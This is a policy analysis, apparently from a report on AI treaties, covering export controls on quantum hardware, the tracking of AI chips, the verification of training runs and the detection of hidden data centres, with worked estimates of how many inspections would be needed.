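The United States gave a partial answer that September. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that a coming generation of machines would have at least 34 qubits at the listed error rates, and that this showed "a high level of technological sophistication". It did not explain why it chose 34 rather than, say, 30 or 50, and it did not claim that a 34-qubit machine could break encryption.

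The physicist Christopher Monroe, a co-founder of IonQ, suggested another explanation in *Multiple nations enact mysterious export controls on quantum computers*, a New Scientist article from 2024. He guessed that the threshold marked the point at which ordinary computers can no longer simulate a quantum one. An exact simulation stores 2^n numbers for n qubits, usually at 16 bytes each. For 34 qubits:

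2^34 × 16 bytes = about 275 gigabytes

A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so it could hold the simulation. In November 2025 researchers in Germany simulated 50 qubits on the supercomputer JUPITER. If Monroe's guess is right, the governments set the line at what a single large server can simulate, well below the limit for supercomputers.

Monroe also objected to the idea itself, arguing that a machine nobody can simulate may still be useless and that restricting research at this stage would stifle innovation. His company sells quantum computers, so it has an interest in looser rules, but he is right that such a machine may be useless. The governments' best reply is that they want to slow rivals down before the machines become useful. That may justify a national control, which a government can change when it likes. It would be a weak basis for a treaty, because members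 would need to agree on the danger they were trying to prevent.

### Coolers, control electronics and materials

A buyer could avoid a control on finished machines by importing the parts. The American and British rules therefore cover qubit chips, control equipment and measuring devices that are specially designed for a controlled computer. They also list several items by their own specifications:

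- refrigerators that provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling at 0.1 kelvin or below, for more than 48 hours
- control chips that work at 4.5 kelvin or below
- very low-noise amplifiers for reading qubits
- equipment that tests wafers at 4.5 kelvin or below
- silicon and germanium with very few unwanted isotopes

The control chips matter because they work in the cold and can sit next to the qubits. Engineers now connect many qubits to warmer electronics by cable, and as the number of qubits grows, the cables take up too much space and slow the machine down.

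Refrigerators are harder to classify. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that basic research tends to use weaker refrigerators and large quantum computers tend to use stronger ones, but admits that the distinction "is not clear-cut".

Controls on parts work best when there are few suppliers. According to a 2026 analysis by the London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), summarised in The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy*, Bluefors in Finland and Oxford Instruments in Britain lead the small group of companies that make the coldest refrigerators on an industrial scale. When Britain refused to license an Oxford Instruments sale to a Beijing research academy, the academy reportedly bought from Bluefors, before Finland's controls had fully taken effect. A treaty that required both countries to refuse the same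 buyers would have closed that gap.

Controlling equipment might not have helped for long. Within two years of the first controls, Chinese organisations were producing their own refrigerators in factories, according to The Quantum Insider. RUSI's *Export Controls Accelerate China's Quantum Supply Chain* argues that the controls sped up this work. China also restricts exports of its own equipment for temperatures below 6 kelvin, and Russia and China have some of the world's capacity to make purified silicon.

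The list of parts also affects rival designs unequally. Superconducting machines like Willow need the coldest refrigerators, while machines that use trapped ions or neutral atoms depend more on lasers and vacuum equipment. Many more companies make lasers than make these refrigerators, and the IISS analysis found that controls on lasers mostly cause delay and expense. If a treaty restricted only the refrigerators, developers could switch to a different kind of qubit.

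### Know-how and foreign researchers

The rules also cover software and technical knowledge for making the controlled parts, and this knowledge is hard to keep within a country. Mondaq's *Canada adopts new export controls on quantum computers and advanced semiconductors* explains that phone calls, training, shared files and cloud access can all count as transfers under Canadian law. Much of the research also takes place in universities, which Walker-Munro (2025) describes in *Moving beyond "dual use"* as lacking robust security cultures.

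Under US law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. If applied strictly, this rule would require American laboratories to get a licence before letting many Chinese researchers work on their machines. Temporary residents earn more than half of the quantum-related degrees awarded by American universities, and the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that a licence requirement would be "devastating" to progress.

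It therefore issued a general licence, a standing permission that covers researchers from China, Russia and other restricted countries. Their employers must report each year who has access to which technology, and must notify the agency within 30 days if such a researcher leaves. The agency can still require an individual licence if someone's access seems risky. This is a sensible compromise for a field that is short of experts, but the United States now has tighter limits on selling a refrigerator to a Chinese laboratory than on training researchers who may later work there.

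Treaty negotiators would face the same choice between strict rules on people, which would slow research in every member country, and loose rules, which would let the most important knowledge spread.

### Are quantum computers easier to monitor than AI chips?

Quantum computers are in some ways easier to monitor than AI chips. IBM, one of the largest makers, had deployed roughly 80 quantum computers by 2025, whereas AI chips number in the millions. An inspectorate could keep a file on every large quantum computer and visit each one.

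A hidden quantum computer would be harder to find than a large AI data centre. Today's quantum computers fit in a room and use tens of kilowatts, so they don't produce the signs that reveal such a data centre. A machine big enough to break RSA-2048 would probably be much larger, but a government could put it inside a secret facility that already had plenty of power.

Inspectors also have no factory like TSMC's where they could count most of the important parts. In The Regulatory Review's *Quantum Technology and Export Controls*, the legal scholars Svetlicinii and Su argue that traditional export controls are a poor fit because the young industry has no established chokepoints. The IISS analysis identifies several, including refrigerators and purified silicon. Both can be right, because a chokepoint for superconducting machines may not matter for other types. Countries also depend on one another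 for supplies. CNAS's *Quantum's Industrial Moment* (2026) notes that the United States relies on foreign suppliers, including China.

Checking a quantum computer's rating would take more work than checking a chip's. A chip's peak speed is fixed by its design, but a quantum computer's error rate changes as engineers adjust it. Inspectors would have to run tests on the machine itself, perhaps more than once. The White House's June 2026 order, *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, gave the Energy Department until 19 December to set up a national centre for assessing quantum computers. Treaty members would need a shared version of that centre, or at least shared tests.

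Cloud access is as much of a problem as it is for AI chips, since IBM, Amazon and others rent out time on quantum computers. The November 2026 American rule on remote access covers advanced AI chips but not quantum computers. But a cloud operator would notice code-breaking more easily than a forbidden AI training run because, under Gidney's estimate, one customer would occupy an enormous machine for days with a recognisable program. A customer might eventually hide the program with blind quantum computing, which keeps a calculation secret from the machine's operator, but researchers have demonstrated it only on a small scale.

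### One treaty, two treaties or national lists?

None of the main AI treaty proposals sets a limit for quantum hardware. Scher and colleagues, Belfield, Aguirre and the others express their limits in FLOP, chips or kinds of AI system. The MIRI draft's definition of an AI chip would exclude today's quantum computers, because their makers do not design them mainly for AI.

The best argument for a single treaty is that governments could use the same licensing offices, customs officers and reporting system for AI chips and quantum computers. Britain already lists quantum computers and computers with advanced AI chips in the same entry, PL9014. Starting now would also be cheap, because there are few machines to register. CNAS expects quantum computers to begin moving from laboratories into practical use over the next three to five years. If a treaty limited only AI chips, developers would have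 a reason to look for other hardware.

But AI chips and quantum computers would need different thresholds, inspectors and member states. Taiwan is essential for AI chips, while Finland hardly matters for them but does matter for quantum refrigerators. A dispute about qubits might also delay an agreement on AI, where the evidence of danger is stronger.

A separate quantum treaty would avoid these complications, but the leading powers seem to have little reason to sign one. The United States and China would each like to read the other's secrets, and giving up large quantum computers or opening them to foreign inspectors would limit their own intelligence agencies. Drafters of AI treaties can at least argue that an uncontrolled system would threaten every country, including the one that built it.

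National export lists demand much less, since they already exist and the White House order directs American officials to harmonise them with allies. But they only restrict sales and don't limit what a country builds for itself. China's Zuchongzhi 3.0 has 105 qubits and an error rate close to Willow's, and China has no obligation to declare it under another country's export list.

For now, quantum hardware is better controlled through national lists than through an AI treaty. The main danger is code-breaking, which governments can reduce by changing their encryption, and the treaty would gain little from counting machines that do not train leading models. It should still require members to report any large AI model trained partly on a quantum computer, because a limit written only in FLOP would miss the quantum part of the training.

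## How would chips be tracked and their use checked?

Governments could track AI chips mostly with existing methods: serial numbers, a shared registry, random inspections and software that estimates a chip's location. Checking what the chips compute is harder. The most thorough proposals for this rely on chip features that chipmakers have not built yet, so an early treaty would depend on inspectors visiting data centres.

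### One chip from factory to scrap

No international registry of AI chips exists, though Belfield has proposed one, as have Scher and colleagues. Under their plans, the record of an H100 would begin at TSMC, which prints the processors onto silicon wafers. A standard wafer has room for about 60 H100 processors. The factory would report how many wafers it processed, how many working processors it got from them and how many it scrapped. Inspectors could compare these figures with the factory's purchases of blank wafers. They would also have to watch the rejects being destroyed, because makers often sell partly faulty chips with the bad sections switched off.

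Memory makers would report how many stacks of high-bandwidth memory they sent to each packaging plant, which would give inspectors a second way to check how many chips the plant made. If a plant received 500,000 stacks and declared 90,000 finished H100s, which use five each, it would have 50,000 left over, enough for another 10,000 chips. The plant would have to show inspectors the spare stacks or explain what happened to them.

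The packaging plant joins the processor to its memory, so it is a good place to register the chip. Many current ideas about inspecting AI chips come from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which notes that makers often burn a serial number into the chip. Inspectors can read the number through software and on the hardware itself. Tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can copy could provide a more secure identifier, but Ansari says this technique needs more research.

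When Nvidia or a server maker sold a chip, both seller and buyer would report the transfer. Inspectors could look for sales that only one side had reported and compare the rest with customs records. The buyer would then report the building where it installed the chip and how it connected the chip to other chips. An inspector could visit and read its serial number.

A resale would need the same pair of reports, and the seller would stay responsible until the buyer confirmed delivery, which would keep the chain of custody unbroken. Repairs would also have to be recorded, because a faulty chip may go back to its maker and then be sent to a different customer. At the end of the chip's life, an inspector would match its serial number to the record and watch it being destroyed.

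### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors could not visit every chip, but a random sample would reveal a large loss. Suppose a company has 10,000 registered chips and has secretly sold 1% of them. Each chip that inspectors pick has a 99% chance of being in its place, so the chance that n checks all succeed is about 0.99^n. To be 95% confident of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors need that chance to be 5% or less:

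n = log(0.05) / log(0.99) = 298.1, so 299 checks

| Share of registered chips missing | Checks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the total, so 299 checks would also be enough to detect 1% missing from a million chips. But that 1% is 10,000 chips, which would make a powerful secret cluster. To detect 1,000 chips missing from 5 million, inspectors would need about 15,000 checks.

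The calculation works only if inspectors choose which chips to check and the owner has no time to substitute other chips for missing ones. A missing chip doesn't prove cheating, since companies lose things and make record-keeping mistakes. A sample drawn from the registry also cannot reveal chips that nobody registered.

### Locating a chip by the delay in its replies

Inspectors could check some locations without travelling. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that proves its identity. The server measures how long this takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways:

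maximum distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds / 2

Suppose a chip's owner has declared that it is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a server in Singapore. If the chip's reply to the server takes 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 900 kilometres from Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be there. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the limit is 3,000 kilometres, so the chip could be in Hainan, or it could still be in Kuala Lumpur on a slow network.

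A quick reply can therefore rule out distant places, but a slow one says very little about where the chip is. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, and cables rarely run straight, so the true distance is usually well below the limit. Measurements from several servers narrow the area but cannot distinguish between two buildings in the same city.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. Relaying the messages through another computer adds delay, which makes the chip look farther away. But the method depends on keeping the chip's cryptographic key secret. The institute estimated that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*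 reports a successful demonstration on H100s.

A chip in a box cannot reply to a delay check, so IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using delay checks first and sending inspectors, or asking for a live video tour, when something looks wrong. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that signal checks give better value than inspections and work best alongside a few inspections.

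### What Nvidia and others have deployed

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for managing data centres. The customer installs a program that sends data on the chips' condition and use to Nvidia's cloud service. The tool can also use network delays to estimate where chips are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. It cannot switch chips off. Nvidia made the tool generally available in May 2026 and published the program's source code so that customers could see what it does (NVIDIA, 2026).

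Using the tool was voluntary at first, which made it a weak defence against smuggling, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Nvidia later reportedly required it for Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status. On 30 November 2026, the company extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It announced this just before Congress questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

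The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That is little more than 1% of the 8.1 million Hopper and Blackwell chips installed by the end of 2025. Nvidia also visits customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there. But it has not explained how it will enforce the new requirement or penalise customers who ignore it, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes.

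Google's parent company, Alphabet, may have gone further by tracking the location of its own chips, called TPUs, across its data centres to protect them from theft. Two unnamed sources described the tracking to Reuters in 2025, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet has an easier task than a treaty inspectorate because it owns both the chips and the buildings.

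In March 2026 the chip industry's American trade association publicly called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him they could do it, though never in writing. Nvidia's own product now makes it hard to claim that tracking is infeasible when customers cooperate, but it doesn't show whether the software would work against a government trying to deceive it.

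A treaty could reuse this technology but should not leave Nvidia in charge of it. Nvidia earns money from the customers it would be checking, and foreign governments would not accept location reports from an American company as neutral evidence. An international inspectorate could instead run its own landmark servers and query the chips directly.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It was not yet law on 5 December 2026. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final version. Congress still had to pass that bill,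 and it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

A June 2026 text in the U.S. House of Representatives would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exports. The mechanism could be an on-site audit, regular confirmation from a trusted company that it still controls the chips, or a signal check with a landmark server. The department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and customers. It could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it.

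That record would be the closest thing yet to a chip registry, but the act would exempt chips inside the United States. If a treaty limited every member, inspectors from other countries would need the same information about those chips too.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version of the act would cost the US government only about $12 million up to 2031.

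Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the Act for requiring "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random. An owner who can predict an audit can move chips before it starts. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations by requiring short notice and random selection. Rehman also objects to the long deadlines. After the first year, officials would have another year to assess stronger mechanisms and then up to two more years to require them.

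Supporters and critics also disagree about whether the act would open the way to remote shut-off. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for it, maintains that the text forbids kill switches. The June text states only that nothing in the act directs officials to require features that hinder a chip's operation; it does not ban them. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

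### Checking what the chips compute

An inspector who finds every chip in its declared place still doesn't know what the chips are doing. The simplest check is to compare the operator's job records with the work its chips could have done. A cluster of 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator declares 500,000 hours of jobs and 100,000 hours of idle time, 120,000 hours are unaccounted for. At half the chips' peak 16-bit speed, those hours would be enough for a training run of about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would need approval under the MIRI draft.

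Those records can be checked against data from electricity meters and network equipment. A cluster that drew full power for a week was not idle, and chips in a large training run exchange data constantly. But power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy by combining power, network and chip data. Nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work.

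Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs are secret training runs and the software misclassifies 5% of both secret runs and innocent jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the secret runs along with about 50 innocent jobs. Inspectors could use the results to decide where to look, but not to accuse anyone.

Shavit proposed a stronger check based on a model's weights. Each chip would save a copy of the weights in its memory at occasional, random moments. It would compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the copy changes, and store the hash where the owner cannot alter it. The owner would keep a record of the training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights.

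Inspectors would later pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes. The owner would have to produce a training record that explains each hash. Inspectors could then re-run parts of the declared training to check whether it produces the saved weights. Re-running all of it would take as much computing as the original training. The results would not match exactly because of small differences between machines, and researchers still have to find a method that tolerates those differences without accepting a false record.

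The number of chips to inspect follows the same logic as the search for missing ones. If inspectors take one sample for each training period, Shavit's formula becomes:

chips to inspect = log(1 − p) / log(1 − share × logged)

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, "share" is the fraction of the owner's chips that took part, and "logged" is the chance that a participating chip saved a copy. Consider a run of about 10^25 FLOP that lasts 30 days. At an H100's full speed it needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of a stock of 100,000. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, 95% of the participating chips will have at least one. For a 90% chance of detection:

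log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.038 × 0.95) = about 63 chips a month

Shavit estimated that catching a run of this size anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. The number of inspectors would rise roughly tenfold for the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a smaller run leaves traces on fewer chips. The guarantee of catching a run also applies only to runs at least twice as large as the limit, because copies of the model saved before a run reaches the limit are not evidence of a violation.

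AI chips are also used for work other than AI, which makes their use harder to check. Shavit found no simple way for a chip to distinguish training a model from running a scientific simulation, so some chips would have to be exempt. Inspectors could then verify the use of only those chips that the owner let them monitor.

Later proposals rely less on any one method. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the research organisation RAND set out six largely independent approaches. These include security features inside chips, monitoring devices that inspectors attach to the hardware, and programmes that protect whistleblowers. A government that defeated one check would still have to get past the others. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue that giving inspectors more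 access can often make up for missing technology. Governments in a hurry could therefore accept more intrusive visits now and replace some of them with automatic checks later.

### How ready is the technology?

Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms in April 2026. "Usable now" means that working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research. "Needs R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that it has no clear route to becoming a product.

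| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Usable now |
| Software that recognises AI training | Usable now with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs R&D |
| Chip location checks | Near-term in software; needs R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
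| Chip registry and supply-chain tracking | Near-term; analysis of trade data usable now |
| Secure areas in chips that certify what work they ran | Needs R&D |
| Proof of how a model was trained | Needs R&D |
| Separate guard processor that records training | Needs R&D |
| Remote checks of a chip's licence | Near-term with existing security features; needs R&D against governments |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |
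| Physical inspection | Usable now |
| Refusing access to cloud customers | Usable now |
| Limits on connections between chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling of chips | Needs R&D; speculative politically |
| Export controls | Usable now |
| Licensing of large training runs | Usable now for reporting; needs R&D for enforcement by hardware |
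| Controls on factories and equipment | Usable now for monitoring and equipment limits; near-term for full production controls |

The table suggests that treaties limiting who holds chips would be easier to check than treaties limiting what the chips compute. Counting operations would be the most direct check on a training limit. H100s already have counters that track their operations, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and an owner could interfere with them. A guard processor, in a sealed case between the AI chip and the rest of the computer, would be harder to manipulate, but nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the work. The H100 also has secure areas that certify its work, but Ansari found that they did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, as all leading training runs are.

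Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms. Spreading them widely enough through the world's stock of chips would take another four years. If work began at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would be in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments could shorten the wait by retiring old chips early, but they would have to replace or compensate for millions of them.

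The finished mechanisms would not have to be unbreakable. A government with a specialised laboratory can probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing so on thousands would be slow and expensive. Ansari argues that the aim should be tamper evidence, meaning that an attack leaves marks an inspector can find, as with the seals the IAEA puts on nuclear equipment. Sabotage during design or manufacture is a greater danger because it could affect every chip of a type. To look for it, inspectors would have to examine the design and cut open samples from the production line.

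### Trade secrets, military data and remote shut-off

AI companies will object that inspectors could steal their models or learn how they train them. Shavit's design partly answers this objection. A hash of a model's weights reveals almost nothing about them, and owners could remove the storage drives from the sampled chips and send the chips to a neutral site, so inspectors would not have to enter the data centre. The re-run is harder to protect because it requires someone to process the real training data. Shavit suggests doing it on a computer cluster that both sides trust. The cluster would hold valuable secrets from several countries, so its operators would need to wipe it after each check and let both sides guard it.

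Military data centres are harder to check because even the number of chips they hold may be secret. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial answer called managed access. During a challenge inspection, a state may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and let inspectors choose a limited number of rooms at random. A chip treaty could use similar rules to confirm how many chips a site holds without examining what the chips are doing. It could also cap the number of chips at sites with this protection, since a government could otherwise put a forbidden training run in a military building and refuse to answer questions about it.

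Remote shut-off attracts the strongest opposition. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Importing countries worry that if the United States controlled the switch, it could threaten to disable hospitals, banks and research centres in a dispute unrelated to AI safety.

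One reply is that chips can be tracked without an off switch. A location check only reports problems, and the IAEA has worked for decades without the power to turn off a reactor. Without an off switch, however, a government could expel the inspectors and keep using its chips.

Another reply is to divide control of the switch among several governments. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip needs a fresh licence from time to time and falls to 1% of its normal speed without one. If every government had to approve each renewal, any one of them could stop the others' chips by doing nothing. If chips kept running until all the governments agreed to stop them, a government that broke the treaty could veto the shutdown of its own chips. A majority vote avoids both problems, but the United States and China would each have to accept that other countries could switch off their data centres.

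## Could hidden data centres be found, and how long would a compute limit last?

Inspectors could probably find an undeclared data centre of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if its owner did nothing to hide it. Smaller ones look much like other commercial buildings, yet 1,000 H100s would need less than two weeks to complete a training run that the MIRI draft forbids. The search would also get harder every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

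### Known chips, new chips and hidden chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, divide enforcing a chip treaty into three tasks. Inspectors have to prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bring every new chip under monitoring, and find the existing chips that nobody declared. They argue that the search for undeclared chips would fail first as violations came to need less computing power.

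Monitored chips are easier to control because inspectors know where they are and can have them switched off if doubts remain. A lower limit would require inspections at more sites and cost more, but the inspections would work the same way.

Governments can control the supply of new chips as long as so few companies make them, since governments could stop production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. A secret factory might become practical if much simpler chips were enough to violate the treaty, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres that used its chips.

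Inspectors looking for undeclared chips have no address to start from, and smaller sites give fewer signs of their presence. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that locating hidden chips gets less attention than monitoring known ones. Seven of the eight would use on-site inspectors. Aguirre's plan and the "Compute Pause Button", which Koopmanschap helped to write, contain no measures for finding hidden chips.

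The ranking is persuasive on technical grounds. But the analysis leaves out legal, commercial and political obstacles, as well as how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. A government that expelled the inspectors would immediately defeat the controls on known chips, regardless of the size of its data centres.

### How many chips have a known owner?

The best public count comes from Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, it traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, including small known companies and unknown owners.

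The data centres Epoch AI has identified hold about 3 million chips, only 15% of the total. A determined search could find more, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites, using permits, company documents and satellite images. A treaty inspectorate could also demand sales records and declarations.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s running at half speed on 8-bit numbers could reach 10^24 FLOP, the level of the MIRI ban, in about 17 minutes. One owner is very unlikely to hold all the missing chips, but the figures don't rule out many smaller hidden clusters.

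### What satellites and power records can show

Smaller data centres are harder to identify because their distinguishing signs are weaker. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis for sites that nobody is trying to hide. The last column uses the MIRI draft's assumptions about speed.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power use | Satellite images | Power records | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
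|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | A huge constant load, like that of a smelter or a large cryptocurrency mine | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | A visible load, but similar to those of factories and large hospitals | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hotels and supermarkets | Similar to a hospital or cold store | 12 days |
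| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Similar to millions of businesses | 4 months |

Cooling equipment is the best clue visible from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but has to get rid of 10 megawatts of heat. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers, and one with 100 has no distinctive equipment outside.

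Power records can show that a customer uses the same large amount of electricity day and night, but not what the electricity is used for. One estimate, probably an undercount, puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Inspectors could visit all of these, along with the factories and cryptocurrency mines that have similar loads. But the same research estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses have loads that size.

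Satellites can observe a site without any government's agreement. Aircraft can take sharper pictures but need access to the country's airspace, and obtaining power records requires the electricity company's help. Combining these sources helps because a site that looks ordinary in one may stand out in another.

The figure of 10,000 is based on a single open study, which tested software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the study cannot show exactly where detection starts to fail. Intelligence agencies may also do better than public researchers.

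Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if owners tried to hide their data centres, inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think 100,000 would be difficult to hide, but acknowledge that they investigated this question only lightly.

The MIRI draft would require owners to declare clusters as small as 1/625 the size of the smallest that can be reliably identified in satellite images. To find clusters between these two sizes, inspectors would depend mainly on employees who report violations, informants, sales records and building permits. These sources are also scarcer at small sites, which employ fewer people.

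### Why a fixed limit weakens

The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents assumes that a dangerous training run will always need the same amount of computation. If that amount keeps falling threefold a year, as in the 2024 study by Anson Ho and others that Scher and colleagues cite, the limit would have to fall just as fast:

16 / 3^t = 1, so t = log(16) / log(3) = about 2.5 years

By then one H100 could do what 16 can do today. A single RTX 5090 gaming card, which equals about 0.4 of an H100, would match today's 16 H100s after about 3.4 years.

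The trend also makes hidden data centres harder to find. A project that needs 100,000 H100s now would need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. A project that satellites could easily spot today would then fit into a building that looks like a supermarket from above.

The threefold figure is a historical average with wide uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year, also based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a different method, placing 179 models and 38 tests on one scale of ability. Its estimates of efficiency improvement were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

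Algorithmic progress may be much slower for small training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Earlier research had estimated a total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, they could account for less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year.

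The difference arises because some methods help more as training runs get larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a method saves only 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If most progress comes from such methods, a ban on large runs would make many new methods less useful, and the limit would last longer than the threefold figure implies.

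That evidence is weaker for clusters near the MIRI line, because Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, and 16 H100s could train far larger ones. Another small-scale test, the NanoGPT speedrun, suggests the opposite. Volunteers compete to train the same small model as fast as possible on standard hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. Part of that gain comes from using the hardware more efficiently, so the amount of computation has probably fallen by less.

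| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until one H100 can do the work of 16 |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.8 years |
| 2-fold | 4 years |
| 3-fold | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | 1.5 years |

### Better methods or more computing power?

The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Better methods add a threefold gain each year, so the combined effect is equivalent to a fifteenfold annual increase in computation. A treaty that capped training runs would stop the fivefold growth, but the threefold gains could continue.

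The newest data mix the two sources. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first and largest stage of training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. Since February it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

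This doesn't mean that the computation needed for a given ability is now falling seven times as fast, because a developer can also reduce the loss by training a larger model with the same methods. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, without saying how much each contributed, and to a lesser extent to automation. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though he thinks this unlikely.

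AI may speed up the search for better methods. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in previous years, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that the use of AI in research could explain about 80% of the acceleration. If methods also improved twice as fast, the computation needed would fall ninefold a year, and the 16-H100 line would last about 15 months. This is only an illustration, because METR measured overall improvement, not just the gain from better methods.

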